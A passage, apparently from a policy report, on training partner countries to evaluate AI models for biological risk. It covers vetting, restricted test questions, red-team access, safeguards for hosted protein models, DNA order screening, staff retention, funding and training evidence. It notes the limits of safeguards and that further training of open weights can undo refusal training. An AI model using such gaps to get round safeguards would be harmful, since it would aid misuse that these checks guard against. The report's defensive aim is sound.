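**Vetting.** Microsoft shares sensitive biological data and code through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. A training programme can ask trainees for the same details before giving them restricted material, then call their employer on a publicly listed number to ask which task requires it. The programme should review access every year and end it on the day a trainee changes jobs. Vetting can't predict who will later become careless or angry, so even approved trainees should see only what their task requires.

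The simplest way to store restricted test questions is on an encrypted computer that never connects to the internet, kept in a locked room with a register of who has used it. Trainees must not paste the questions into a commercial chatbot to translate them. That would hand the questions to another company, and the test would become worthless if they ended up in training data. Alternatively, the owner of the questions can keep them on its own server, where trainees work remotely and can export only the scores. This requires a dependable internet connection but not a secure room.

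**Legal protection.** A developer's waiver binds only the developer. The police may still treat an attempt to defeat a safeguard as a computer crime, so the authorisation needs to cite the national law that permits the work. A public agency should also find out whether a freedom-of-information request could force it to release the log. NIST notes that export controls and rules on dual-use research may affect what American trainers communicate about biological evaluations, where and how, so they need legal advice before they prepare slides for a workshop abroad.

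Some partner countries will lack a vetting service, a secure room or any legal protection for testers. The programme can still teach the whole procedure there with invented secrets, and give remote access to a few restricted questions if the law allows. A regional institute with better facilities could hold the remaining restricted questions. The programme should not replace a missing law with a form in which trainees accept responsibility. If an official misunderstood the work, the foreign trainers could go home, but the trainees would face arrest.

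### Whether to share restricted material with partners

The best reason to share is that some of the work can't be done well otherwise. Someone who has only protected a cleaning formula may not recognise a dangerous answer about a pathogen, especially one in a language that nobody at the foreign institute reads. Public documents aren't enough to teach the work, because UK AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish its methods in full. Anyone who wants to learn them all needs access to its staff or to people they have trained. A partner that has to accept foreign conclusions without seeing the evidence also has little reason to trust them.

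Potential members of a trusted network already work outside the main AI countries. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists members from institutions in India, Jordan and Nigeria, although the Forum publishes guidance and isn't used to share restricted test questions.

The main argument against sharing the material is that nobody can take it back. Suppose 20 trainees each have a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. If those chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18%. A change of government could also put the material under the control of people the programme never vetted. Having it may also make trainees targets for criminals or foreign intelligence services.

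In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government argued that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. But Amazon pays a consultancy to test for biological risks, and OpenAI gives SecureBio early access to its models. Companies and governments evidently trust some outsiders under contract, and a partner institution could reasonably ask for the same terms.

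Deciding what to share is easier when the programme starts from the task. To test whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests in Hausa, a partner needs the requests and someone who can recognise a refusal. It doesn't need correct answers, a full description of the threat or a working way around the safeguard. There is a good case for giving the partner remote access to a small set of requests, but the case for sharing the other material is weak unless the partner must make a decision that depends on it. Few of the decisions described earlier, such as whether to launch a ministry chatbot, depend on that material.

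### Safeguards that a university or agency can run

A university that puts a protein model on its own server takes on some of the developer's duties. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes three kinds of safeguard. Access safeguards keep some people out, system safeguards stop those who get in from obtaining harmful results, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. It advises developers to start by writing down what the safeguards must prevent and who might attempt it. A university needs to do the same, or its staff won't know which access applications and alerts to worry about.

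The table assumes a model with about 200 users. The times are planning estimates, and wages and existing equipment will change them considerably.

| Safeguard | Cost of setting up | Upkeep | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User vetting | Two weeks to write the rules and the application form | Up to an hour per applicant, with yearly renewal | Misuse by an approved user, or by someone who borrows the account |
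| Access tiers | Two to four weeks of a programmer's time | A review whenever the model or its tools change | Misuse of the functions that are open to everyone |
| Logging | One or two weeks, plus secure storage | Half a day a week to read samples | Harm done before anyone reads the log |
| Output checks | One to two months, including tests in local languages | Daily review of alerts, and a retest after each update | Harmful results that the filter doesn't recognise |
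| Screening of DNA orders | Free software, and one to four weeks to install and test it | Updates, and several hours for each difficult order | Orders placed with a supplier that doesn't screen |

**User vetting and access tiers** work together. NIST suggests a basic identity check and monitoring for capabilities with many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse. For capabilities with serious potential for harm, such as help with laboratory troubleshooting, an institution might also confirm the user's affiliation and monitor more closely. NIST thinks these measures can manage many of the risks from unsophisticated users. They are less likely to stop determined, well-funded users.

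Tiers can also shut out the people the model is supposed to help. A rule requiring a university email address, for example, would exclude a capable technician at a district hospital. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which draws on interviews with more than 20 experts, recommends setting tiers according to a tool's risk while balancing security with equitable access. Tiered access can cause delays too. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises proposals to restrict biological data but raises this concern about them. A host should agree in advance who can approve urgent access during an outbreak and how to reach them at night.

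An instructor can write 20 applications for trainees to practise on. Most are legitimate, a few contain discrepancies such as an employer that has never heard of the applicant, and two are legitimate but badly written. Trainees tend to reject the badly written ones. Comparing their decisions shows whether they are checking facts or judging applicants' English.

Logging only helps if someone reads the log and knows what to do next. Staff need a written rule for when to question a user, suspend an account or call the police. The log also contains researchers' unpublished ideas and possibly patients' details, so the university should tell users what it records, limit who can read it and delete it after a fixed period.

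**Output checks** are the most expensive item, mainly because staff have to review false alarms. If 200 users send a total of 1,000 messages a day and the filter wrongly flags 1%, staff have ten false alerts to review each day. At ten minutes each, that takes nearly two hours. Weeks may pass without a real case, and reviewers become careless. An instructor can slip a few harmless test alerts into the queue to check whether reviewers still notice them.

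A biological model makes the checks harder, because its output may be a DNA or protein sequence that no reviewer can judge by eye. The host can run software that compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, much as a DNA supplier does.

### Screening DNA orders

A digital design has to be made into physical DNA before a laboratory can use it, and most laboratories buy that DNA from a supplier. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that the supplier can check both the sequence and the customer. If the sequence check flags an order because it resembles something dangerous, someone has to decide whether the customer has a good reason to want it, as a vaccine laboratory often will.

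Two free tools can screen the sequences in customers' orders. IBBIS maintains the Common Mechanism, open-source software that a supplier runs on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send orders elsewhere. The full version compares sequences with reference databases that need several hundred gigabytes of storage and regular updates. SecureDNA, a non-profit foundation, runs its check on its own servers and encrypts the sequences so that it can't read the orders. The supplier needs much less storage but depends on an internet connection and on SecureDNA's continued operation. The Common Mechanism would probably suit a supplier with poor connectivity, and SecureDNA one with no spare server.

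Neither tool replaces a trained person. In one useful exercise, trainees receive invented orders with the software's results and decide whether to approve each one, question the customer or refer the order to an expert. Questioning the customer is the hardest part, because trainees have to ask for evidence without accusing a legitimate scientist.

A university that makes no DNA can still help by buying only from suppliers that screen orders, and by running its own orders through a screening tool first. A government can also set screening policies, which INHR recommends should cover manufacturers and users of synthetic DNA as well as companies that make desktop machines for producing it. These machines let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it, so any check has to be built into the machine or required by the laboratory's own rules.

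Screening may miss a new design that doesn't resemble any known threat. Gavi notes that researchers are therefore working on ways to judge what a sequence might do, as well as what it looks like. NIST suggests having an AI model attach a signed certificate to a design so that the DNA supplier can see where it came from and what the user intended. This would help honest customers more than it would hinder misusers, who could leave the certificate out. Screening also doesn't stop someone from taking a sample from nature or an unlocked freezer, so labs still need an inventory and locks.

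### Why open-weight models weaken these measures

If people can also download the university's model from a public website, someone who fails the vetting can run it at home without the access tiers, logs or output checks. These safeguards still protect against careless or opportunistic misuse of the university's own service. That protection may justify the simplest safeguards, but probably not a filter that takes two hours of staff time a day.

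Some safeguards are built into the model itself. The developers of Evo 2, which generates genomes, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data, and Gavi reports that it performed poorly on proteins from human viruses. But NIST warns that a malicious user who obtains a model's weights can train it further on the excluded data, and that a model may do well on related tasks even without that data. Further training can also undo refusal training. A university therefore has the most control before it releases a model. NTI argues that managed access also protects built-in safeguards, because users have fewer opportunities to remove them.

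DNA screening and laboratory security are less affected because they apply no matter which model produced the design. They are likely to be the better investment for a country where people mostly use downloaded models.

Keeping every model closed would also have drawbacks, because an open-weight model lets a partner institution keep patient data in the country and continue working if a foreign company withdraws its service. INHR recommends that governments analyse the benefits and risks of different forms of release, and consider when to limit access to the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Such limits would apply to a small number of models and leave most open.

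### Getting access to the models

Red-teamers may not be able to use the commercial models they want to test, because developers decide in which countries to offer their models and often release the newest ones to a few approved customers first. A team shouldn't disguise its location to get around this, because that would break the terms of use. Instead, the funder can ask the developer for access on the team's behalf, or a partner in a supported country can run the tests and send back the model's replies.

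A red team could also lose its account, because developers monitor for repeated attempts to obtain forbidden material, and red-teaming involves making such attempts. A scientific affiliation isn't enough to prevent a ban, since some of the users Anthropic blocked in September 2026 were working scientists. The team should get written permission that names the account, tell the developer the testing dates, and know whom to contact if the account stops working. It should also use a separate account from the ministry's live service, because a ban on a shared account could cut off the chatbot for every hospital laboratory.

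Because safeguards can be weaker in other languages than in English, the team should test them in every language that users write in, including any mixture of languages common in local laboratories. A developer may not have anyone who can read these languages, so the team's report needs to include a careful translation with each reply.

Price is usually the smallest obstacle for simple tests and a larger one for tests of AI agents. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 1,000 exchanges of 2,000 tokens cost $20 in total. Running 100 agent tasks that use a million tokens each costs $1,000, and running each task five times costs $5,000. Many models also split languages such as Amharic into more tokens than English, so the same test costs more in those languages. Some public institutions have no credit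 card that works abroad, or need approval to spend foreign currency. A funder can solve both problems by buying the usage credit itself, provided the account belongs to the partner.

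## Keeping the capacity after the funding ends

A country can lose a trained evaluation team without anyone deciding to close it. Suppose a donor trains 12 people, and 30% of the remaining team leaves each year. About eight remain after one year, six after two and four after three (12 × 0.7³ = 4.1). At the end of a 24-month grant, the final report can accurately list 12 people as trained, although about half have left. Some will have emigrated, but the team also loses a microbiologist whose promotion leaves no time for testing.

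The grants are short too. The US awards described earlier last 15 to 24 months, and contracts, recruitment and the course all have to fit within that time. If these take nine months of a 15-month award, the trainees have six months to practise before the money for their server and supervisor runs out.

An evaluator's materials go out of date much faster than a laboratory inspector's. A procedure for locking freezers can last for years, but a question set may be too easy within a year, as some of SecureBio's DNA assembly tasks already are. Results also go out of date when a developer changes the model behind a chatbot, so a team that tested a ministry's chatbot in March can't assume its results still hold in September.

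A team's access to models and restricted questions can end on a fixed date. If the funder bought the computing credits, the team may be unable to run commercial models after the award closes. Permission to red-team a system covers named accounts and dates, and remote access to restricted questions usually depends on a current agreement. The team can still use open-weight models, but someone has to pay for the server.

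### Who stays in comparable programmes

Courses for AI evaluators are too new to have produced much data on retention. The closest evidence comes from laboratory biosafety and from field epidemiology programs, which train people to investigate outbreaks.

*Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa* (Mukanga, Namusisi and colleagues, 2010) traced the graduates of two-year programmes in Uganda and Zimbabwe. *South Africa field epidemiology training program* gives similar figures for South Africa. *Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program* (Shrivastava, Stevens and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who had attended five-day biosafety courses at a regional centre in Johannesburg.

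| Programme | People counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Field epidemiology, Uganda | 178 graduates who enrolled from 1994 to 2004 | 160 (90%) working in Uganda |
| Field epidemiology, Zimbabwe | 83 graduates who enrolled from 1993 to 2004 | 63 (76%) working in Zimbabwe |
| Field epidemiology, South Africa | 66 graduates with a degree and a job in May 2017 | 59 (89%) working in South Africa |
| Biosafety, Johannesburg | 81 usable replies from 402 participants | 80 (99%) had not changed jobs |

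The biosafety figure is the least reliable. The researchers sent the survey mainly by email, many addresses had changed that year, and people who had moved to another job were probably the least likely to receive it. The result is therefore weak evidence about the other 321 participants.

The field epidemiology figures are better, but they include everyone who stayed in the country, even those who changed jobs. In Uganda and Zimbabwe, 105 of the 261 graduates (40%) worked for a health ministry. Others had gone to charities, universities and international agencies, where they may still have been useful to the country. *Building Global Epidemiology and Response Capacity with Field Epidemiology Training Programs* estimates that about 80% of recent graduates worldwide still work for their health ministry or its equivalent. That figure is an estimate rather than a count, and recent graduates have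 had less time to leave.

Retention also varied between countries and over time. Of the 26 people in Zimbabwe's first five cohorts, 11 still worked there, 11 had gone abroad and four had died. In Uganda's first five cohorts, 42 of 49 had stayed. Zimbabwe's losses averaged roughly 8% a year over a decade, well below the 30% in the example. But evaluators with programming skills can take remote jobs with foreign companies, and a count of who still lives in the country would miss those losses.

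### Train-the-trainer

The 12-person team needs three or four replacements a year to stay the same size. If its own members can teach the course, the team doesn't have to wait for another foreign grant. As a planning estimate, two trainers teaching four newcomers for ten days use 60 working days, 20 of their own and 40 of the newcomers'. Training this way costs less than flying in a foreign team, but it takes the best evaluators away from testing.

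The GIBACHT fellowship, part of a German government biosecurity programme, has used this design for years. Mertens, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *The GIBACHT fellowship*, report that it trained 109 fellows from 26 countries in seven cohorts. Each fellowship takes about 250 hours over a year. Fellows write a biosafety or biosecurity scenario for teaching, test it on an audience and then use it at their own institutions. Since the third cohort, they have also had to plan and run training at home and report briefly on how it went.

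The fellows have produced 70 scenarios, and some have set up courses in Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan and Ghana. *Reasons for and barriers to biosafety and biosecurity training in health-related organizations* (Rutebemberwa, Aku and colleagues, 2020) uses data collected at courses that fellows ran in their own organisations, which confirms that some of this teaching took place. But Mertens and colleagues, who work for the institutions that run the fellowship, don't say how many people the fellows taught, and they had not yet measured the long-term results.

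Kenya is a more convincing example because the teaching became part of an institution's regular work. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, after Kenyan staff attended the Johannesburg courses, the national public health laboratory gained a biosafety unit that prepared its own trainers and supported annual refresher courses. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the unit helped write online training for health workers. Such a unit can continue teaching when one of its trainers leaves.

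Trainers on an AI course may go on teaching from slides about models that nobody uses any more, so a programme could require every trainer to have tested a current model within the previous six months.

### Mentoring and twinning

After the course ends, a mentor can help a trainee with problems at work, such as a developer who ignores a report. *South-to-south mentoring as a vehicle for implementing sustainable health security in Africa* (Norlock, Okanya and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot by the International Federation of Biosafety Associations that matched 62 people, 40 of them in Africa, in mentoring pairs. Mentors had several years' experience and at least two of the federation's certificates. The pairs received a discussion topic each month and had to submit at least four short progress reports over the year. Participants paid nothing. If a pair talks for two hours a month, the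 two people together spend about six working days a year on it.

Twinning links a new institution with an established one, often abroad. Norlock and colleagues argue that local mentoring is more sustainable than twinning between rich and poor countries, because twinning doesn't build lasting professional networks at home. A local mentor also understands national law and knows whom to call at the ministry. Their argument is plausible, but they are describing their own federation's programme and did not compare it with twinning.

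AI evaluation has few experienced local mentors so far. A foreign institute is more likely to know which tests have become too easy and may have early access to models. A new team could therefore be twinned with a foreign institute for technical questions and have a mentor from the national biosafety association for everything else. The twinning agreement should specify which tests the new team will run itself, because Kenya has taken part in joint exercises but has no public record of running a model in them.

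The best support for some form of follow-up after training comes from Africa CDC's *End-Term Evaluation of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention*, which assesses the agency's biosafety and biosecurity strategy for 2021 to 2025. It concludes that training worked best when followed by mentoring, evaluation and peer learning, and it lists limited mentoring after courses as a weakness of the strategy.

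### A permanent post and a budget line

A permanent post lets the ministry recruit a successor when an evaluator leaves. While the field epidemiology programmes in Uganda and Zimbabwe were being developed, the university, health ministry and other partners in each country met to define the graduates' careers, so that positions would be available when they finished. Some countries have created new jobs, such as provincial epidemiologist, and others have made the training a requirement for existing ones.

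Mukanga and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons that graduates stayed. They also credit the ministries' part-ownership of the programmes, the professional contacts trainees made, and the field placements, which took up 70% to 75% of trainees' time. Applicants needed at least two years' experience, so many already had careers and families in the country. With so many possible causes and no comparison group, nobody can tell how much the posts contributed.

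*Yemen Advanced Field Epidemiology Training Program*, which includes a survey of 30 graduates, concludes that better public health salaries and working conditions would help keep them.

A small institution may not be able to create a post, but it can write evaluation into an existing job description and protect the time for it. It also needs money for the tests. Running 100 agent tasks five times was estimated earlier at $5,000, so doing this twice a year would need a $10,000 budget line. An institution that can't get this approved should keep to the much cheaper chatbot tests instead of learning a method it will have to abandon.

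Shrivastava and colleagues found that money was also the most common obstacle in laboratories. When they asked what had prevented people from applying their biosafety training, 40 responses mentioned funding and 17 mentioned a lack of support from management.

### Certification and professional associations

Certification gives people a reason to maintain their skills and helps employers find them. Africa CDC's regional certification in biosafety and biosecurity has three levels. An expert committee Africa CDC set up in 2022 reviews the examinations. For the two higher levels, it also reviews each candidate's portfolio, which includes an improvement project, competence assessments and records of further training. The committee is responsible for maintaining a public African Union register of graduates.

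By mid-2025, the programme had trained more than 50 subject experts, 315 people had completed Level 1, and 45 had begun Level 2. The Level 1 graduates average fewer than six for each of the African Union's 55 member states, and they are probably not evenly spread. Masuku (2025), in a presentation for Africa CDC, reported that candidates had taken more than 435 examinations, over 60% of them in Southern Africa. One person can take several examinations, so this is not a count of people.

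It is less clear how many of the 315 remain active. The evaluation's summary gives the number certified but not the number still doing the work, and it describes the integration of trained staff into national personnel systems as weak. Some are certainly active. The African Society for Laboratory Medicine (ASLM, 2026), which helps run the programme, announced a workshop in Ghana in March 2026 to prepare 16 certified regional experts for their role. In *Building Africa’s Biosafety Workforce*, ASLM says the programme must "move beyond numbers". The examination committee could start by publishing how many people on the register have completed further training in the past year.

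A certificate is worth less if employers don't recognise it. In October 2026, Africa CDC announced an accreditation system for its public health courses. It cited a regional review in which only 39% of countries had a framework for continuing professional development and 26% operated one. A recognised certificate also makes it easier to get a job elsewhere, so it may keep trained staff on the continent while their original employer loses them.

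Fees can keep certification going after a grant ends. Africa CDC originally used grants to support participants chosen by member states. In July 2026, it offered Level 1 courses in Tanzania to people who could pay for themselves or find a sponsor, according to Africa CDC's *Regional Training and Certification Program for Biosafety and Biosecurity Professionals (Level 1)*. This makes the programme less dependent on donors but could exclude staff from the poorest laboratories.

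The programme's four specialities are biorisk management, biological waste, biocontainment engineering and the certification of safety cabinets, none of which covers AI. An association that added AI evaluation would have to renew the examination at least once a year, and each certificate should state its date.

### Regional centres

Several countries can share a team that none of them could maintain alone. At 30% turnover a year, each evaluator has a 34% chance of staying three years. A country with two evaluators therefore has a 43% chance of having none left by then (0.657²). For a shared team of 12, the chance is below 1%. This calculation assumes that people leave independently, but all 12 may leave at once if the team loses its funding.

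The centre in Johannesburg offered free courses from 2007 to 2016 with American and South African support. Shrivastava and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Africa still lacked a coordinated, continent-wide equivalent. Africa CDC's certification programme has begun to fill the gap. Its Southern African centre is also in Johannesburg, and the programme added centres in Dar es Salaam in 2023 and Dakar in 2024. ASLM's *Northern Africa Strengthens Biosafety and Biosecurity Capacity Through Regional Centre of Excellence* (2026) reports a first course in Algiers in June 2026. Countries use the shared facilities, and Institut Pasteur de Dakar (2026) taught 27 people from 15 countries in one week in May.

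East African countries are applying the same idea to laboratory auditors, who check whether a laboratory meets quality standards. In Capital FM's *IGAD, partners move to address shortage of animal health laboratory auditors*, a Kenyan veterinary official says relying on foreign auditors can raise costs and delay assessments. In October 2026, regional bodies began training a shared pool of auditors who will also teach others in their own countries.

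A regional AI centre could keep one secure room, one set of restricted questions and one contract with each developer. The participating countries would have to agree on who pays, whose chatbot to test first and which languages to cover. Each country would still need someone at home who can interpret the results. The centre may do little for a country whose staff can't get travel money or visas. Masuku (2025) noted in a presentation that the effectiveness of Africa CDC's strategy varied by region and depended heavily on staffing, funding and coordination.

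### Regular exercises

A team that runs a test every six months will notice that an account has expired or that nobody knows how to start the server. In one useful exercise, someone who has never led an evaluation repeats an old one on a current model, using only the written instructions. The team then corrects the instructions wherever that person got stuck. If the model answers nearly everything correctly, the team retires the old questions.

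Two people who spend a week on exercises twice a year use 20 working days, and the computing for a simple chatbot test costs very little. There is less evidence for exercises than for the other remedies. In Shrivastava and colleagues' survey, 15 suggestions were for longer courses or refreshers and 17 for more practical training. These suggestions show what participants wanted, but they are not evidence that such training would have preserved their skills.

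### The aid cuts since 2025

These programmes depended heavily on foreign money, much of it American. *Contributions of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* reports that between 2015 and 2017 the CDC supported field epidemiology training in all 17 countries reviewed and helped 15 of them teach biosafety and biosecurity. USAID, the main American aid agency, was a partner in the Tanzanian and Nigerian field epidemiology programmes.

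The US government paused foreign aid in January 2025 and two months later announced that it was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes, though it later reinstated a small proportion. Several European countries also cut aid. *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions* cites an estimate that worldwide aid for health fell by 22% from 2024 to 2025.

These figures cover all health aid, including medicines and clinics, so they don't measure the loss of biosecurity training. Some training did stop. *USA’s exit from the WHO and freeze on USAID funds globally* reports that USAID stopped supporting several training and fellowship programmes at universities around the world. The 2025 essay *Disinvesting in the future leadership of global health has already begun* warns that losing such opportunities will weaken the future leadership of global health.

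The State Department's threat-reduction work continued, with the changed aims and shorter list of African countries described earlier. A partner institution could therefore still find American money for a biosecurity course, but the Department put less emphasis on what happened afterwards.

Other funders have supported some of the work:

- **Charities.** Daily Maverick's *Beyond infrastructure*, a commentary by staff of Brown University's Pandemic Center, reports that the Carnegie Corporation is paying for three years of the centre's biosecurity leadership programme for Africans. The 2026 cohort has 36 people, and five to seven participants a year will get year-long placements. The previous funder was another charity, Sentinel Bio, so this grant didn't replace lost government money.
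- **Other governments.** Norway and Britain supported biosecurity courses in Cape Town and Trieste for people from more than 30 countries, according to the Global Partnership's *SIMBA project updates April 2026* (2026).
- **African institutions.** Africa CDC spends about 30% of its budget on training. In June 2026, Africa CDC announced that it could receive and manage money directly from the Pandemic Fund, an international fund for outbreak preparedness. The approval gives it a new way to obtain money but doesn't guarantee any for biosecurity training.

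Canada, the World Bank and NTI had supported Africa CDC's strategy alongside American agencies. Having several funders probably makes a programme harder to end suddenly, but also means more applications and reports.

### Short awards and the aim of self-sufficiency

The funders say they want the work to last, but their awards are short. In its January 2025 notice on laboratory biosecurity, the U.S. Department of State aimed to minimise partners' need for outside money and technical help within 15 months. In its 2026 notice on AI molecular models, the department wrote that "Sustainability is paramount" and hoped for self-sustaining groups of specialists in priority countries, but those awards last at most 24 months.

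Training one field epidemiologist takes two years. Africa CDC's strategy ran for five years, and its evaluators found that many countries still relied on donors and had not made the work part of their national systems. A new AI team is therefore unlikely to become self-sufficient in two years unless its institution already has the posts and budget for it.

Short awards let a funder stop paying for a project that isn't working, and several in a row can support a long programme. The 2026 AI notice, for example, favours plans for follow-on activities under other US programmes. But a ministry can't responsibly create a permanent post in the hope of a renewal, especially after a change of priorities as abrupt as the one in 2025.

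The rule that foreign organisations can't lead the AI projects makes it even harder for them to become self-sufficient. The American lead manages the budget, deals with the Department and may hold the contracts with AI developers. A foreign partner can spend two years running tests without learning to do any of this. The rule may simplify oversight, but American funding doesn't require it, since foreign organisations could lead projects under the January 2025 notice.

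A partner that joins as a subrecipient can ask for the developer accounts to be in its own name. It can also plan for the evaluator's salary from the start. For example, if the post costs $20,000 a year, the grant could pay all of it in the first year and half in the second, with the ministry paying the other $10,000. When the grant ends, the ministry then has to find another $10,000 instead of the full $20,000. If the ministry can't commit to the first $10,000 before the project begins, the partner should ask for a smaller project.

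## What evidence exists that training improves biosecurity

The most direct evidence would be a study that followed people trained to test AI systems for biological risk and checked whether their countries' safeguards improved. The US State Department's two competitions on AI molecular models are too recent to have produced a final evaluation. Any 24-month project from the first would run until at least November 2026, and projects from the second could run until mid-2028 or later. The closest evidence comes from older training in biosafety, laboratory management and threat reduction.

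Researchers often evaluate training at four levels, which Kirkpatrick set out in 1959: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. In an AI course, a trainee might enjoy the lesson on grading (reaction), pass a quiz on it (learning), have two people grade every answer in the next real evaluation (behaviour), and so find a fault that a ministry repairs before launch (results). Most evaluations stop at learning. *Evidence from 617 laboratories in 47 countries for SLMTA-driven improvement* (Yao and Luman, 2014) cites a 2005 international meeting which concluded that programmes usually count trainees and test their knowledge, but rarely check whether their daily work changes.

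### Knowledge tests before and after a course

Trainees almost always score higher at the end of a course than at the beginning. The US government paid for biosafety and biosecurity training at 12 laboratories in Azerbaijan as part of its threat-reduction work. *Implementation and evaluation of a training program* (Johnson, Akhundova and colleagues, 2015) reports on 24 annual refresher courses there, with 196 participants in total. The median test score rose from 30% to 75% in 2013 and from 57% to 82% in 2014.

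If mostly the same staff attended both years and the tests were equally difficult, the second year's starting score suggests that they had kept about 60% of the first year's gain (27 of 45 points). A programme that tests people only on the last day of a course can't measure how much they retain.

Trainees took the same test before and after the course, so some of the gain could come from remembering the questions. Most tests had about 25 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and if the multiple-choice questions had four options, a score of 30% is close to chance. Bechtel National, the contractor that ran the courses, employed one of the authors. Johnson and colleagues left behaviour and results to a later, long-term evaluation.

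A smaller course in Burkina Faso had a similar result. *Strengthening Biorisk Management Capacities in Burkina Faso* reports that 15 staff from the ten main laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens took a five-day course, and their knowledge and skills increased by 31.7% between tests taken before and after it. The lowest score rose from 33.3% to 79.6%. The highest was already 88.9% before the course, so that person had little room to improve and may not have needed to attend.

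Training on other subjects can produce gains at least as large. *Outcome of capacity building intervention for malaria vector surveillance, control and research* describes a Nigerian workshop where 12 participants' average score on laboratory techniques rose from 37.4% to 77.2%. When nearly every course produces a large gain, gains don't help much in telling good courses from mediocre ones. They are still worth measuring, because a course that produces none has almost certainly failed.

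Participants' opinions are even less useful for this purpose. In Azerbaijan, about 97% of trainees on a related set of courses thought the topics would help them in their daily work, and nobody rated the clinical or epidemiology courses as poor or below average. Organizers can use such feedback to find a bad translation or a rushed lesson, but not to establish whether anyone can do the job.

The organisers of an AI course could improve on these tests cheaply. They could write two versions of equal difficulty, give each trainee one before the course and the other after it, and repeat the test a year later. They could also replace some of the questions with a task, such as finding the mistakes in a short evaluation report.

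### Changes that trainees report at work

In the survey of biosafety trainees from the regional centre in Johannesburg, Shrivastava and colleagues went beyond knowledge and asked about safety practices in the trainees' laboratories in the six months before and after the course. Affirmative answers rose from 50% to 84%, with increases in all four areas covered: safety policies, management's engagement, safety programmes (such as having a safety committee) and hazard assessments.

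The improvement is large, but the evidence for it is weak. If the 321 participants who gave no usable reply changed nothing, the average improvement across all 402 would be about seven points instead of 34. Respondents also relied on memory, answering in 2015 about courses held as early as 2008. About 70% of them worked in laboratory management, so many were in effect grading themselves. The researchers also counted "not applicable" as a yes, which raises the scores. This would create a false improvement only if people chose that answer more often for the period after the course.

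Among the 68 survey respondents who knew of national safety rules, affirmative answers rose from 53% to 86%. Among the 13 who didn't, they rose from 31% to 70%, a slightly larger gain. Thirteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result gives countries without biosecurity laws no reason to wait for one before training laboratory staff. It is less reassuring about evaluators, who depend on an authority with the power to act on their findings.

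### Audit scores in the SLMTA programme

The strongest evidence of changed practice comes from Strengthening Laboratory Management Toward Accreditation (SLMTA), a programme that began in Rwanda in 2009. It teaches medical laboratories to manage quality, for example by keeping proper records, maintaining equipment and correcting mistakes. Although SLMTA is not a biosecurity programme, it includes a detailed audit of each laboratory before and after the training, which biosecurity programmes often lack.

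Laboratory staff attend three workshops. After each one, they carry out improvement projects at work, with regular visits from a supervisor or help from a mentor. Auditors use a World Health Organization checklist of 111 items in 12 sections to score the laboratory out of 100% and give it up to five stars. A laboratory needs 55% for its first star and 95% for its fifth.

By the end of 2013, the programme had trained 1,923 people from 617 laboratories in 47 countries. Of these laboratories, 302 had completed the programme and a second audit. Over about 16 months, their average score rose from 39% to 64%, the share with no stars fell from 85% to 30%, and the weakest laboratories improved most.

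| Score at the start | Gain in points | Average before and after | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24% | 37 | 19% to 56% | 59 |
| 25–34% | 26 | 30% to 56% | 66 |
| 35–44% | 23 | 39% to 62% | 73 |
| 45–54% | 20 | 48% to 68% | 59 |
| 55–64% | 20 | 59% to 79% | 23 |
| 65% or more | 9 | 75% to 84% | 22 |

Yao and Luman had no comparison group of laboratories outside the programme, so the gains could have other explanations, such as regression to the mean. A laboratory that gets an unusually low score on a bad day will probably do better next time, even without help. This could account for some of the 37-point gain in the lowest group. But regression to the mean should also pull the highest scores down, and the laboratories that started at 65% or more gained nine points, so it can't easily explain the average rise.

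Laboratories might also have been improving without training. The programme's figures allow a rough check, because countries enrolled laboratories in groups over several years. If all laboratories had been improving anyway, later groups should have started with higher scores. In Uganda, the median starting score was 34% for the 2011 group and 35% for the 2013 group. Ethiopia's first group started at 40% in 2010, and its three groups in 2013 started at 30%, 41% and 35%. By contrast, Uganda's first group finished the programme at 66% and Ethiopia's at 59%.

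These figures make it less likely that the gains would have happened without help, but they don't rule it out, because the later groups had a different mix of laboratories. In Uganda, for example, 47 of the 55 laboratories in the second group served a district or a primary care facility, compared with ten of the 21 in the first. Countries may have begun with the laboratories most likely to improve.

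Two other problems are harder to check. Some auditors may have been inconsistent until the programme introduced formal training and certification for them, and nobody had measured how much two auditors would disagree about the same laboratory. Both authors also worked for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), through which most of the money came. There is good evidence that these laboratories came to meet more of the checklist's requirements, and fairly good evidence that the programme was a major cause. The 25-point average is a less reliable measure of how much the programme contributed.

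Gains also varied widely between countries. Eight Kenyan laboratories went from a median of 36% to 86%. In Malawi, 27 laboratories went from 38% to 48%, and 19 of them still had no stars. *Laboratory system strengthening and quality improvement in Ethiopia* reports an average gain of 15 points across 44 laboratories. The first group gained 18 points and the second gained 11, though that difference could be due to chance. One laboratory gained more than 50 points and two scored lower than before, so a funder that promises an institution the average result will often be wrong.

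### How much of this concerns biosecurity

The checklist section closest to biosecurity covers facilities and safety. *A comprehensive review of the SLMTA literature part 2* (Luman, Yao and Nkengasong, 2014) combined results from 126 laboratories in 12 countries and found that the average score in this section rose from 47% to 74%. The documents and records section improved most, by 34 points. Better records may help a laboratory notice a missing sample, but staff may not follow the procedures they write.

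Facilities and safety improved less in the six Mozambican laboratories covered by *Working toward a sustainable laboratory quality improvement programme through country ownership*, where it was among the four areas with the smallest gains, each below 15 points. Cost may be one reason, since a laboratory can rewrite its complaints procedure for free but has to pay for a new door or ventilation system.

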